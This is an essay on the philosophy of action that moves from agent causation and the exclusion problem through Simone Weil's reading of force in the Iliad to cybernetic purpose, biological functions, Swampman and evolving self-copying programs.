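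Defenders of agent causation reply that it is less exotic than it sounds. Erasmus Mayr argues that things cause changes throughout nature, and that human agency is not essentially different. For instance, we say that acid dissolves metal, not only that events in the acid do. Helen Steward holds that agents *settle* what their bodies will do, and that any analysis of settling in terms of events will be circular. In later work she describes the agent as sustaining the process of action. This makes Broad's question less pressing, because the agent is no longer just a trigger. But a causal theorist will ask what sustaining a movement is, if not the agent's states continuing to guide it.

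Hornsby rejects both approaches. She thinks it is a mistake to look for something that connects an agent to her action, because the action already is the agent doing something. The agent causes what follows from the action, as when a driver slams on the brakes and brings the car to a stop. For Hornsby, a woman raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it, in trying exercises her capacity to raise it, and her arm goes up because she tries. So neither the man nor the climber acts intentionally, because the neuroscientist's intervention pre-empts the man's capacity, and the climber's hands loosen without his exercising any capacity to let go.

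Hornsby admits that her account is circular, since it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise one. The account may still be true, and physiologists can still break the capacity into parts to see how it works. But it cannot help someone decide whether a bacterium acts, because they would first have to know whether the bacterium has the relevant kind of capacity.

### Whether physical causes leave the agent anything to do

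The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a related worry about the mind in general, known as the *exclusion problem*. If the firing of certain nerve cells is enough to move an arm, there seems to be nothing left for an intention to do. The intention could be a further cause only if the movement had two sufficient causes, and it is hard to believe that every human action does.

Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, argues that the disappearing agent raises the same problem at another level. When you reach for a cup and it ends up in your hand, we could say that you, your intention or your neurons caused this. These answers conflict if we accept the principle that two distinct things at different levels never both cause the same effect. Some philosophers apply this principle starting from nerves and muscles, and fear that the agent has nothing left to cause. Others, such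 as Taylor, are certain that agents cause things and infer that no event or state could be the real cause.

The simplest solution is to reject the principle, as Karen Bennett does. Two sufficient causes are suspicious when they are independent, as when two marksmen happen to hit the same victim at once. An intention is not independent of the neural activity that realises it (the activity in which the intention consists on that occasion), so both can be causes without coincidence.

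Others keep the principle and ask which cause is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it contains enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In Stephen Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's scarlet color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but its redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

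Christian List and Peter Menzies made this idea precise in 2009. On their account, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

1. In all relevantly similar situations where F is present, G is present.
2. In all relevantly similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

Let F be your intention to take the cup and G your reaching for it. In similar situations, you reach if you have the intention and don't if you lack it, so both conditions hold. Now let F be the exact pattern of neural firing that realises the intention. You reach whenever that pattern occurs, but in some similar situations you also reach when a slightly different pattern realises the same intention. The second condition therefore fails, so the intention causes the reaching and the exact pattern does not. List and Menzies thus use the exclusion principle to rule out the physical cause.

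This result depends on how brains work. If a slight change in the firing would have stopped you from reaching, the exact pattern would have made a difference. Denying that firing neurons cause movements is also strange, since surgeons can make a limb twitch by stimulating the brain. A more modest conclusion, that the intention is often the most informative cause to cite, already answers the charge that intentions explain nothing.

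Himmelreich sketches how the same reasoning might make the agent, rather than her intention, the cause of the cup's being in her hand. This is harder because her presence is not enough, since an agent who sits at the table with no wish for coffee will leave the cup alone. Himmelreich lets F stand for the agent when she acts, understood as a bundle of properties that includes her mental states. But if the bundle includes everything needed for her to act, it is not surprising that the result follows, and her intention seems to account for most of it.

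The exclusion argument gives a reductionist two unattractive options: the agent is the same thing as her mental causes, or she contributes something extra. Robert Wallace proposes a third in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*. Dancers moving in a certain arrangement make up a ballet, though the ballet is neither the same thing as several dancers moving nor something separate from them. In the same way, mental processes in the right arrangement make up a person's acting. The climber's fear works almost independently of the rest of his mind, so too little of him is involved for the process to count as his letting go. Wallace still needs to say how much is enough, since people also do things intentionally out of fear, such as running from a dog. But his proposal shows how an agent could consist of mental processes without disappearing.

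### Reasons that justify

Restoring the agent does not explain how her reasons work. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in a special sense that asks for a reason. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house. Asked why once more, he says the water contains poison and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer describes more of what he is doing and shows the point of the previous description. If he says that he was unaware of pumping any water, he was not pumping it intentionally. Anscombe concluded that his understanding of what he is doing helps to make it the action it is, and is not a separate event that precedes the action.

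Such understanding also sets a standard for the action. In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. An intention is like the shopping list because, if the action doesn't match it, the mistake is in the action.

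In 1961 A. I. Melden argued that reasons cannot be causes, because a cause and its effect are logically independent, while a driver's wish to signal is logically connected with her signalling on purpose. Davidson answered this kind of argument. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. The logical connection is between our descriptions of them, and it does not prevent one from causing the other.

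Davidson nevertheless agreed that a reason shows what there was to be said for an action from the agent's point of view. The disagreement is about whether a causal account can capture this. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused him to loosen it, but they did not cause this *by* giving him a reason. A causal theorist has to explain what it would take for a desire and belief to cause an action by giving the agent a reason for it.

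A pocket calculator's circuits respond only to voltages, but they are arranged so that its outputs follow the rules of arithmetic. Perhaps brains respond to good reasons in the same way, through an arrangement of cells that respond only to chemicals and electricity. The critic will point out that a faulty calculator obeys the laws of physics just as well as a working one. We call its answers wrong because we wanted it to do sums, and the theorist still has to find what sets the standard for a brain's responses.

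The philosopher John McDowell generalised the point. We can make something intelligible by showing that it is as it rationally ought to be, or by showing that it is an instance of how things generally happen. McDowell allows that reasons can be causes, but he argues that no number of explanations of the second kind could replace explanations of the first. On this view, scientists can discover what enables a creature to think and act without thereby discovering what thinking and acting are.

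Some philosophers go further and treat explanations by reasons as irreducibly about goals. They answer Davidson's challenge by considering what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. She eats it for her health if she would have eaten it even had it tasted bad but would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy. This test separates the two reasons, but most philosophers would expect something in Mary to make these statements true, and the obvious candidates are desires that cause her to eat.

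### Whether there could be a theory of agents

Critics in the tradition of Wittgenstein and McDowell put these arguments as a dilemma for any physical or mathematical theory of what an agent is. Either the theory uses a term such as "function", "information" or "fitness" that already assumes a difference between going right and going wrong, or it uses no such term and cannot draw distinctions that everyone recognises.

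Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add two illustrates both sides of the dilemma. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits the rule "add two", but it also fits "add two up to 1000 and four after that". If a theorist says that the pupil's rule is whatever he is disposed to write, then the pupil can never make a mistake, because whatever he writes is what he was disposed to write. If the theorist says instead that the rule is what the pupil would write if his brain were working properly, then he can make mistakes, but "properly" is the sort of term that the theory was meant to explain.

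Defenders of the project reply that human beings are finite and that evolution produced them from simpler things. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte of computer memory. A child takes in a limited amount through the senses while growing up, and a brain can do only so much computation in that time. Natural selection also works by small steps, each of which has to produce something that can survive. Whatever lets people follow rules and act for reasons must have come about in this way, so it should be explainable. If philosophers have failed to explain it, perhaps they lacked the tools, and people who study brains and build computer programs may find new concepts.

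The critics accept that a causal history leads from chemistry to people, and that engineers might build artificial agents without a theory of agency. But they deny that this history would tell us what agency is. Someone who asks which events in the brain make seven a prime number has misunderstood what mathematics is about, and the critics suspect that the search for a causal definition of agency rests on a similar misunderstanding.

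The argument from finiteness is a good reason to expect a full causal explanation of how people come to act, but it does not answer this suspicion. The dilemma, however, only summarises how past attempts at a theory of agents have failed. It does not prove that such a theory is impossible, so each new attempt has to be judged separately. A theorist may use the word "function" without presupposing norms, provided that she can define it by facts that involve no norms and the definition counts as mistakes the same cases that we would. Many have tried to define it by natural selection, although critics object that some traits spread by chance rather than because they were useful.

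## The objection from force and the soul

Philosophers of action mostly choose examples in which an action changes the world and leaves the agent as she was. Larry, for instance, comes home from the barber with shorter hair but otherwise unchanged. Violence may be different. On one view, force and the soul act on each other, so force changes both the person who uses it and the person who suffers it. If so, explaining a blow only by the agent's desire and belief would miss part of what happened to the agent.

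The French philosopher Simone Weil (1945) states this view most fully in *The Iliad, or The Poem of Force*, an essay on Homer's epic about the siege of Troy. She wrote most of it in 1939 and 1940 and published it in French, under a pseudonym, in the first winter of the German occupation. Mary McCarthy's English translation appeared in 1945.

### What force does to both sides

Weil defined force as whatever turns a person who undergoes it into a thing. Killing does this literally, since a corpse is a thing, but she thought that a threat could do it to someone still alive. In the poem, Achilles meets the unarmed Lycaon, a young son of King Priam of Troy. Achilles had captured and sold him once before, and Lycaon kneels and offers a ransom for his life. Achilles calls him "friend", tells him that a better man has already died and that Achilles will die too, and kills him. In Weil's account,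 Lycaon becomes "simply matter" while still alive, when he understands that Achilles will not spare him. Presumably she meant that nothing he thought or wanted could now affect what happened.

Slavery does the same thing more slowly. Weil noticed that the captive women in the poem weep aloud for Patroclus, Achilles' dead friend, because they may weep for themselves only when mourning one of their masters. She could also draw on her own experience, having left teaching in 1934 to work in Paris factories for about 24 weeks in all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* (2018). In letters quoted in Salmon's *Simone Weil's Homer*, she describes a foreman who demanded 800 pieces an hour when 400 already felt like hard work. By straining, she reached about 650. She had expected such treatment to make her rebel, but it made her docile.

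Weil's account of the person who holds force starts from the observation that other people slow us down just by being there. We step aside for a passer-by differently than we do for a billboard, and we move about a room differently when we have a visitor. People at a powerful man's mercy lose this influence because they dare not get in his way or express a wish. Nothing makes him hesitate, so he loses what Weil called "the tiny interval that is reflection", which normally comes between an impulse and an act. Without that pause he can be neither just nor prudent. He also overestimates his strength, a condition Weil compared to intoxication.

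The war in the poem swings back and forth as a result. After one good day, the Greeks turn down an offer of Helen and her riches, which they came for, because they now want all of Troy. Two days later they have fled for their lives, and their commander, Agamemnon, wants to sail home. Hector, the leading Trojan, could let them go, but he insists on destroying them and is soon killed.

Fighting also changes people's goals. Weil pointed out that Troy is worth little to Odysseus, whose home is going to ruin while he is away. But soldiers who have lost their friends find it unbearable that so much suffering should bring only a modest gain, and in the end only destroying the enemy seems enough. This is awkward for any account that takes an agent's goal as given and explains only how the agent pursues it.

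Boymal, in *The Failure to Pause*, takes Weil to mean that both the strong and the weak are diminished as thinking beings, not that they suffer equally, so the strong are still responsible for what they do. Weil had held a similar view since at least 1934, when she wrote that power weighs as pitilessly on those who command as on those who obey. Baracchi, in *Force*, traces the later version to the few weeks Weil spent with the anarchists in the Spanish Civil War in 1936. Weil told the novelist Georges Bernanos that when people know they can kill without punishment, they kill, or at least smile encouragingly at those who do.

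### Whether Homer supports her

Weil's other main scene is Priam's visit to Achilles, who has killed Priam's son Hector and kept the body. Priam kneels, clasps Achilles' knees and kisses his hands. Achilles thinks of his own father, wants to weep, and pushes Priam away. Weil writes that he does this as freely as if an inert object were clinging to him.

But in Homer's Greek he pushes Priam away *gently*. Salmon accuses Weil of suppressing the word to strengthen her argument. Weil did translate the word, but wrongly, as "un peu" ("a little"), and McCarthy's English version leaves it out. James Holoka, who edited the essay in 2003, thinks that Achilles is distracted by grief and still sees Priam as a human being. Another classicist, Seth Schein, accused Weil of "tendentiously" misreporting crucial details. Werner (2024), in *A Ilíada de Simone Weil*, replies that Schein is the tendentious one,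 because the slips are very few and the translation is otherwise of high quality.

This slip matters to her argument because people are gentle with someone whose feelings they have noticed. If Achilles was gentle, he had kept some of the hesitation that Weil says power removes, even though he held all the power in the scene. She comes close to admitting this later in the essay, when she returns to the same evening. The two men have eaten together and sit admiring each other, and she calls this one of the poem's rare moments of grace.

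Sheila Murnaghan (2004), in a review of *Simone Weil's The Iliad or The Poem of Force*, makes the broader criticism that Weil's interpretation is reductive, though she thinks it decisively refutes anyone who reads the poem as a simple celebration of war. Homer's warriors know what war costs and still want the fame it brings, and for them killing is an achievement as well as a horror. Murnaghan complains that Weil never mentions how Achilles, after explaining why the fighting is pointless, is drawn back into it. This is slightly unfair, since Weil quotes both his speech against fighting and his later vow to avenge Patroclus, though she says little about how he gets from one to the other. Murnaghan also suspects that the scholars who praised the essay were deferring to Weil's experience of war, but Mackinnon (2004), in *Response*, answers that they probably just liked it.

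Murnaghan's criticism suggests that reflection restrains violence less than Weil hoped. Achilles has weeks to think, thinks clearly, and then kills more people than before. Losing the pause for thought may explain some cruelty, such as a blow struck in impatience, but much violence is deliberate.

### Is this an objection to mechanism?

Someone might explain Lycaon's death mechanically by saying that Achilles sees an enemy, wants revenge, believes a sword will provide it, and forms an intention, which his nerves and muscles then carry out. A critic inspired by Weil could say that this describes Achilles as a fixed device that exerts force when triggered, like a torpedo. A language-model agent may also be such a device if nothing it does alters the model. Achilles differs from these devices because each killing affects how he will meet the next person who begs. The critic could add that Lycaon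 appears in the explanation only as a target, which is how force had already made Achilles see him.

Weil's own view of the soul was partly mechanical, though. In *Gravity and Grace* (1952), a selection from her notebooks, she wrote that all the natural movements of the soul obey laws like those of physical gravity, and that grace is the only exception. Her example is someone who shows that he needs another person, however slightly, and finds that the other draws back. Weil also thought that people draw their moral energy from outside, as they do food and air, and mistake it for their own because it is usually available. *"Gravity" in the Thought of Simone Weil* (Pirruccello, 1997) discusses how she used the conservation of energy and the growth of entropy to build a scientific model of the soul.

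In her essay on the *Iliad*, Weil wrote that the men who decide battles no longer plan, because they have become either inert matter or blind momentum. She thought this was why Homer compares them to fires, floods and frightened cattle. So she could not have objected that a mechanical description of these men is false. She thought such descriptions are true of us much more often than we like to believe, and that the exceptions matter most.

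A mechanist can agree with nearly all of this and reject only the supernatural part. Moments of courage and love may have causes too, even if they are rare. A delay between an impulse and an act isn't mysterious either, since an engineer can build one into a switch. Reflection also requires that the other person's situation be able to change what happens next during the delay, and Weil thought that this takes attention. But the mechanist can try to explain that as well.

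### Taking part and managing

A distinction drawn by P. F. Strawson in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) helps address the complaint that a mechanist looks at people as things. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will normally resent it only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are part of being in a relationship with someone. Strawson contrasted this involvement with the "objective" attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train. We can pity, fear or fight someone we see this way, but we cannot really quarrel or reason with him.

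We often take the objective attitude towards people who are severely deranged. We can also take it for a while towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity or as a rest from the strain of being involved with them. A nurse who calms a delirious patient is managing him, but she may do it with great kindness. So the objective attitude is not the same as Weil's force, although force would be hard to keep up without it.

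Strawson also asked whether we should give up resentment and gratitude if determinism were true, that is, if earlier causes fixed everything people do. He thought we could not do so for long, and that determinism would give us no reason to try. We excuse people because they slipped, did not know, or were out of their minds, and discovering that all behaviour has causes would not show that everyone is always in one of these conditions.

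If Strawson is right, a complete mechanical account of Achilles would not require anyone to see him, or Lycaon, as a thing. A neurologist can know exactly what happens in her husband's brain when he loses his temper and still be angry with him for shouting. The critic's complaint therefore fails against mechanical explanation in general, though it is fair against someone who wants such explanations only to steer other people. Weil would probably add that this habit gets harder to break with practice.

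### Modelling the change

That leaves the complaint about the fixed device. The mechanist's reply is that when two things change each other, we have ordinary feedback, and scientists have modelled feedback between people for a long time. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, published equations for arms races in 1939. If x and y are the amounts that two hostile nations spend on arms, then

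rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

and a matching equation holds for y. The constant k measures how strongly a nation reacts to its rival's spending, a measures how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g stands for its standing grievances. If both nations have the same constants and g is positive, spending levels off when a is larger than k and grows without limit when k is larger. Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, which is very close to Weil's description of men without the interval of reflection.

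But *k* and *a* never change, so Richardson's nations still follow fixed rules, though each responds to the other. To capture Weil's claim, a model must let each use of power change the rule by which the agent chooses. This is easy to do. Suppose a commander expects resistance to his orders with probability *e*, and stops to think about an order only if *e* is at least 0.1. After each order, *e* moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if someone resisted and a fifth of the way towards 0 if nobody did. Starting from 0.5, it falls to 0.4, then 0.32, and after eight unopposed orders it is about 0.08, so he no longer stops to think.

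His subordinates change too. Suppose each of them speaks up only while the risk of punishment seems low. In the poem, the common soldier Thersites makes complaints that Weil considered perfectly reasonable, and Odysseus beats him with a staff until he sits down in tears. A soldier who learns from this keeps quiet, so he never finds out whether speaking has become safer. The commander counts the silence as agreement, which lowers *e* further and makes him more likely to strike the next person who objects.

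Eventually he attacks an enemy who is not afraid of him. One defeat raises *e* to about 0.27 and he starts to think again, but after five more unopposed orders he stops thinking. Weil described the same pattern in the victor who feels invincible although he may have lost only a few hours earlier. She might not have minded the arithmetic, since she wrote that retribution for the abuse of force works automatically and with "geometrical rigor", and regretted that modern Europeans use ideas such as limit and equilibrium only in technical subjects.

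The model is an answer, at least in principle, to the complaint about the fixed device. A fixed rule still governs how *e* changes, but that is a problem only if people change in ways that follow no rule at all, and Weil did not believe they do. We would need evidence from outside the model and the *Iliad* to know whether real commanders behave like this one.

The ethical point is harder to capture, because the only mistake the model can represent is a wrong estimate of resistance. Imagine a more careful tyrant who gives orders only to people who cannot resist him. His estimate soon falls close to zero and is accurate, so he never suffers the defeat that would make him think again. By the model's standard nothing has gone wrong with him, whereas Weil would count him among the most thoroughly ruined of men. We could add a number for how much he cares about other people's suffering, and let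 it shrink each time he ignores them. The model would then represent his coming to care less, but not that he ought to have gone on caring, or that he had wronged anyone.

This gap counts against the claim that a causal account includes everything that matters about an agent. It is no reason to reject the model as an explanation, since a historian's plain record of a massacre has the same gap. The account can still be useful to someone who already cares about the people under him. For example, a commander who learns that he will stop thinking after eight unopposed orders can give one of his officers the right to refuse the ninth.

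## How purposes can arise without a designer

The commander in the model could make only one kind of mistake because the person who wrote the model allowed for only one. But in nature, a heart can fail and a hunting cat can miss although nobody decided what counts as success for them. Mechanists explain this with feedback, which keeps a system moving toward a target, and with natural selection and learning, which can set the target.

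### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. The three were a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer. They proposed to ignore what a thing is made of and to study only how its surroundings affect it and how it affects them. They sorted behaviour by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is *active* if the thing itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone does not, and neither does a soaring bird.
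- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Otherwise it is random.
- Purposeful behaviour uses *feedback* if signals from the goal correct it along the way.
- Feedback behaviour is *predictive* if it anticipates where the goal will be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going.

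They said that not all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random, so the goal is not part of how the gun works. But they called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

The torpedo uses negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour could be considered to require it. This is hard to reconcile with their own scheme, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a frog striking at a fly too quickly to correct its movement by sight. Perhaps they meant that the frog must at least see the fly before it strikes, since they required signals from the goal only "at some time".

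A simple rule shows how negative feedback works:

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. Suppose the torpedo is 8 degrees off course. If *k* is 0.5, each correction halves the error, so it falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If *k* is 1, a single correction removes the whole error. If *k* is between 1 and 2, the torpedo overshoots, but by less each time. If *k* is above 2, every correction increases the error. With *k* at 2.5, an error of 8 degrees becomes 12 on the other side, then 18 on the first side, then 27 on the other.

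Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light and fails by swinging ever wider. They compared it with patients who have a damaged cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in voluntary movement. Wiener later called the condition "purpose tremor" in his book *Cybernetics*, as *The Things We Do* mentions. The resemblance gave physiologists a definite hypothesis about how a purpose can fail when the muscles are sound, though it doesn't prove that the patient's trouble is a fault in feedback.

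Feedback also removes an old objection to final causes, that they seem to require a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of the error it measures now. If a current pushes it aside, the error grows and the torpedo turns back, so it can arrive at the same place by many different paths without any future event causing it to turn.

### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, who later defended agent causation, argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that these definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing's relation to its surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever something moves past it. The definitions also left "correlation" unexplained, and in the ordinary sense any two objects are correlated somehow. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without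 tacitly relying on human purposes. For example, a stone that rolls downhill ends up at the bottom, and it is fair to ask why the bottom isn't its goal.

Taylor thought having a purpose requires a desire and a belief, though the person need not be aware of them. For example, a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or mechanical sense organs and controls steered it. This is a good answer to the case of the stone, because the car, unlike a stone, turns when the man turns. But the reply does not show that the goal belongs to the car. A human driver who mistakes a stranger for his enemy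 has gone wrong by his own standard, whereas the automatic car has done exactly what its controls make it do.

The torpedo has the same difficulty. In 1943 German submarines began firing torpedoes that homed on the noise of a ship's propellers, and the Allies responded by towing noisemakers behind their ships. A torpedo that hit a noisemaker had reduced its error to zero but failed the German navy, and nothing in its steering determined whether its goal was the ship or the noise. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler added in 1959 that the object being sought may not exist. A cat can wait at a mousehole with no mouse inside, so there is nothing for its behaviour to be correlated with.

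Feedback explains how a thing pursues a target, but not what makes that its target. The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued that feedback machines have no ends at all, because they need nothing. A mechanist can reply that natural selection sets the targets of living things, as the navy set the torpedo's.

### What parts are for

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Even a small advantage can spread a variant through a population. If one animal in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring than the alternative, and chance does not eliminate it, carriers will make up half the population after about 700 generations. As many such variants accumulate, they can produce an eye or a wing.

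Daniel Dennett argued that selection also produces reasons that nobody has thought of. A cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest and, while still blind, pushes the other eggs out. The reason is that it would otherwise have to share the food, but neither the chick nor its parents know this. Dennett called such a reason a "free-floating rationale". It explains the behavior because chicks that pushed eggs out in the past ate better and left more descendants.

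Whether such a reason deserves the name is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, opinions divide over whether Darwin eliminated purpose from biology or gave it a natural basis. Philosophers who take the second view have tried to say exactly what a function is. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

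1. Z is a consequence of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Both are consequences of having a heart, but only pumping is a function, because it is the reason we have hearts. Wright meant the definition to cover tools as well as organs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes two problems with Wright's definition of function. First, suppose a man grabs an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The current flows because he is holding the pole, and he is still holding it because the current flows, so by the definition the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright later required the consequence to be beneficial. Second, a heart too diseased to pump fails the definition's first condition, so it seems to have lost its function, but we want to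 say that it has a function and is failing to perform it.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander solved this second problem by looking at a thing's ancestors. For Millikan, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and exists partly because they did. In 1991, Neander defined a body part's function as whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for it. A man's pineal gland can therefore be for secreting melatonin even if it secretes none, because he inherited it from people whose glands secreted it.

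This partly answers the dilemma that critics in Wittgenstein's tradition posed for any theory of agents. The definition refers only to copying, effects and descent, which involve no norms, yet it distinguishes broken hearts from working ones much as a doctor would. The resulting norm is modest, however. A tapeworm's hooks are for gripping the gut, so a hook that slips has malfunctioned, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help the tapeworm.

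According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Harvey said in 1616 that the heart's chief function was to transmit and pump the blood. He knew nothing about natural selection, so he cannot have meant that selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping. Millikan and Neander reply that they were not defining the ordinary word "function". People likewise talked about water for centuries before chemists found out what it is.

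A trait can also lose a function. The ancestors of emus flew, but an emu's stunted wings are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore define a trait's function only by recent selection, including the continuing removal of harmful mutations that keeps an organ working.

### Chance and Swampman

Many traits spread by luck, a process biologists call *genetic drift*. In a population of 10,000 bacteria, a new mutation that makes no difference to reproduction has one chance in 10,000 of eventually spreading to all of them. If functions came from whatever history made a trait common, drift would give functions to traits that have none. Neander's definition avoids this, since such a trait did not spread because of anything it did.

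A trait that spread by luck and is now useful is a harder case. If worse variants keep appearing and dying out, selection is maintaining the trait, so the trait has acquired a function. If no variants appear, selection has nothing to act on, and under the definition the trait has no function, however useful it is. This result is slightly odd, but biologists could accept it. Drift is a bigger problem in practice, because showing that a trait is useful now is not enough to establish what it is for.

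Donald Davidson's *Swampman* (1987) tests the importance of history more severely. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical replica of Davidson, who is standing nearby and dies. The replica walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors, so on Millikan's and Neander's definitions its heart is not for pumping. *Teleosemantics* tries to explain what thoughts are about by the functions of the states and organs involved. On such a theory, Swampman's thoughts would not be about anything.

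Many people find this absurd. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* adapts Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* to ask whether Swampman does not laugh if you tickle him. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophical colleagues, whose most important reason for not adopting the theory was Swampman.

Davidson agreed that Swampman has no thoughts when he first appears, but for a different reason. He thought that people come to mean things by learning words as they deal with actual things, and Swampman has learned nothing. Defenders of selected functions can add that our sense of who has thoughts comes from ordinary cases, in which whatever behaves like a person also has a person's history. This reply is reasonable, but a surgeon repairing Swampman's heart would know what counted as repairing it, which suggests that a body's present organisation can also set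 a standard for how its parts should work. Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to look for purpose in self-maintenance, where history matters less.

### What the frog's signal means

A frog's eye contains nerve cells that respond to small dark things moving across its view, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. It usually gets a fly, but it will also snap at a small lead pellet flicked past it. In that case the cells' signal is mistaken if it means "fly" but accurate if it means "small dark thing". Jerry Fodor objected that we cannot determine from the history of selection which it means. Nearly all the small dark things that passed ancestral frogs were flies, so frogs that snapped at small dark things were also snapping at flies, and both descriptions explain their success equally well.

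Millikan considers how the rest of the frog uses the signal. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when it brought food to the stomach, so she takes the signal to mean something like "food here", which makes it mistaken when the frog sees a pellet. Neander considers what the eye can detect. The cells were selected for responding to small dark moving things because this helped frogs eat, so on her view the signal was accurate and the failure came later, when the frog got no food. Each answer relies on a real part of the same history, which gives no obvious reason to prefer one.

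PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to the whole approach. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, said that no existing naturalistic account is enough to pick out the fine-grained content we assume mental representations have.

This indeterminacy seems to be only a small problem in the frog's case. Perhaps there is no fact about which of the two its signal means, because nothing the frog does depends on the difference. The torpedo's goal was indeterminate in a similar way, but the German navy could at least say what it had wanted. People are harder to explain, because the woman on the railway platform was thinking of Maria and not of just anyone who looks like her. She can also check whether someone is Maria by asking a question that only Maria could answer. A theory of selected functions would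 have to explain how more complicated abilities like this one narrow down what a thought is about, and so far it has done so only in outline.

### Programs that copy themselves

Selection cannot start until something makes copies of itself, so the mechanist also has to explain the first copier. Computer models of evolution such as Tierra and Avida avoided the problem by starting with a self-copying program that somebody had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in their language. These instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and begin or end a loop.

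In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited number of steps and cuts it in two again. Instructions and data are the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner as it runs. There is no score, and nothing rewards copying. When copiers take over, the memory fills with near-identical strings, which the experimenters detected by how well it compressed. They ran each of these conditions 1,000 times:

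| Starting population | Rounds | Runs taken over by copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written copier | 128 | 22% |

In the last condition, 128 rounds was sometimes long enough for a takeover, so the near absence of takeovers in the third suggests that the initial noise rarely contains a copier that survives. Copiers also emerged without mutation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that they arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

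*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first study, revises that conclusion. Its detector runs a program repeatedly beside random partners and checks whether at least 48 of the program's 64 bytes persist, so it can find a copier before it takes over. With the usual interactions, the first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Generating strings at random took about 29 million, but only 450,000 when half the bytes were instructions. Randomly changing a few bytes at a time also found a copier sooner than the interactions did, provided that the new bytes came from a well-chosen mix.

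Interaction therefore lets a copier spread, but it is not an especially good way of finding one. The earlier control showed something different, that mutation was unnecessary. Interaction's limited role makes the origin of copying less remarkable and, if anything, helps the mechanist, who needs only luck to produce the first copier and selection after that.

On Millikan's definition, the first copier's loop has no function, because it arose by accident, like Swampman's heart. Its descendants' loops exist because earlier loops copied them, so their function is to copy. If a mutation breaks one of these loops, the loop has malfunctioned, even though nobody specified what it should do.

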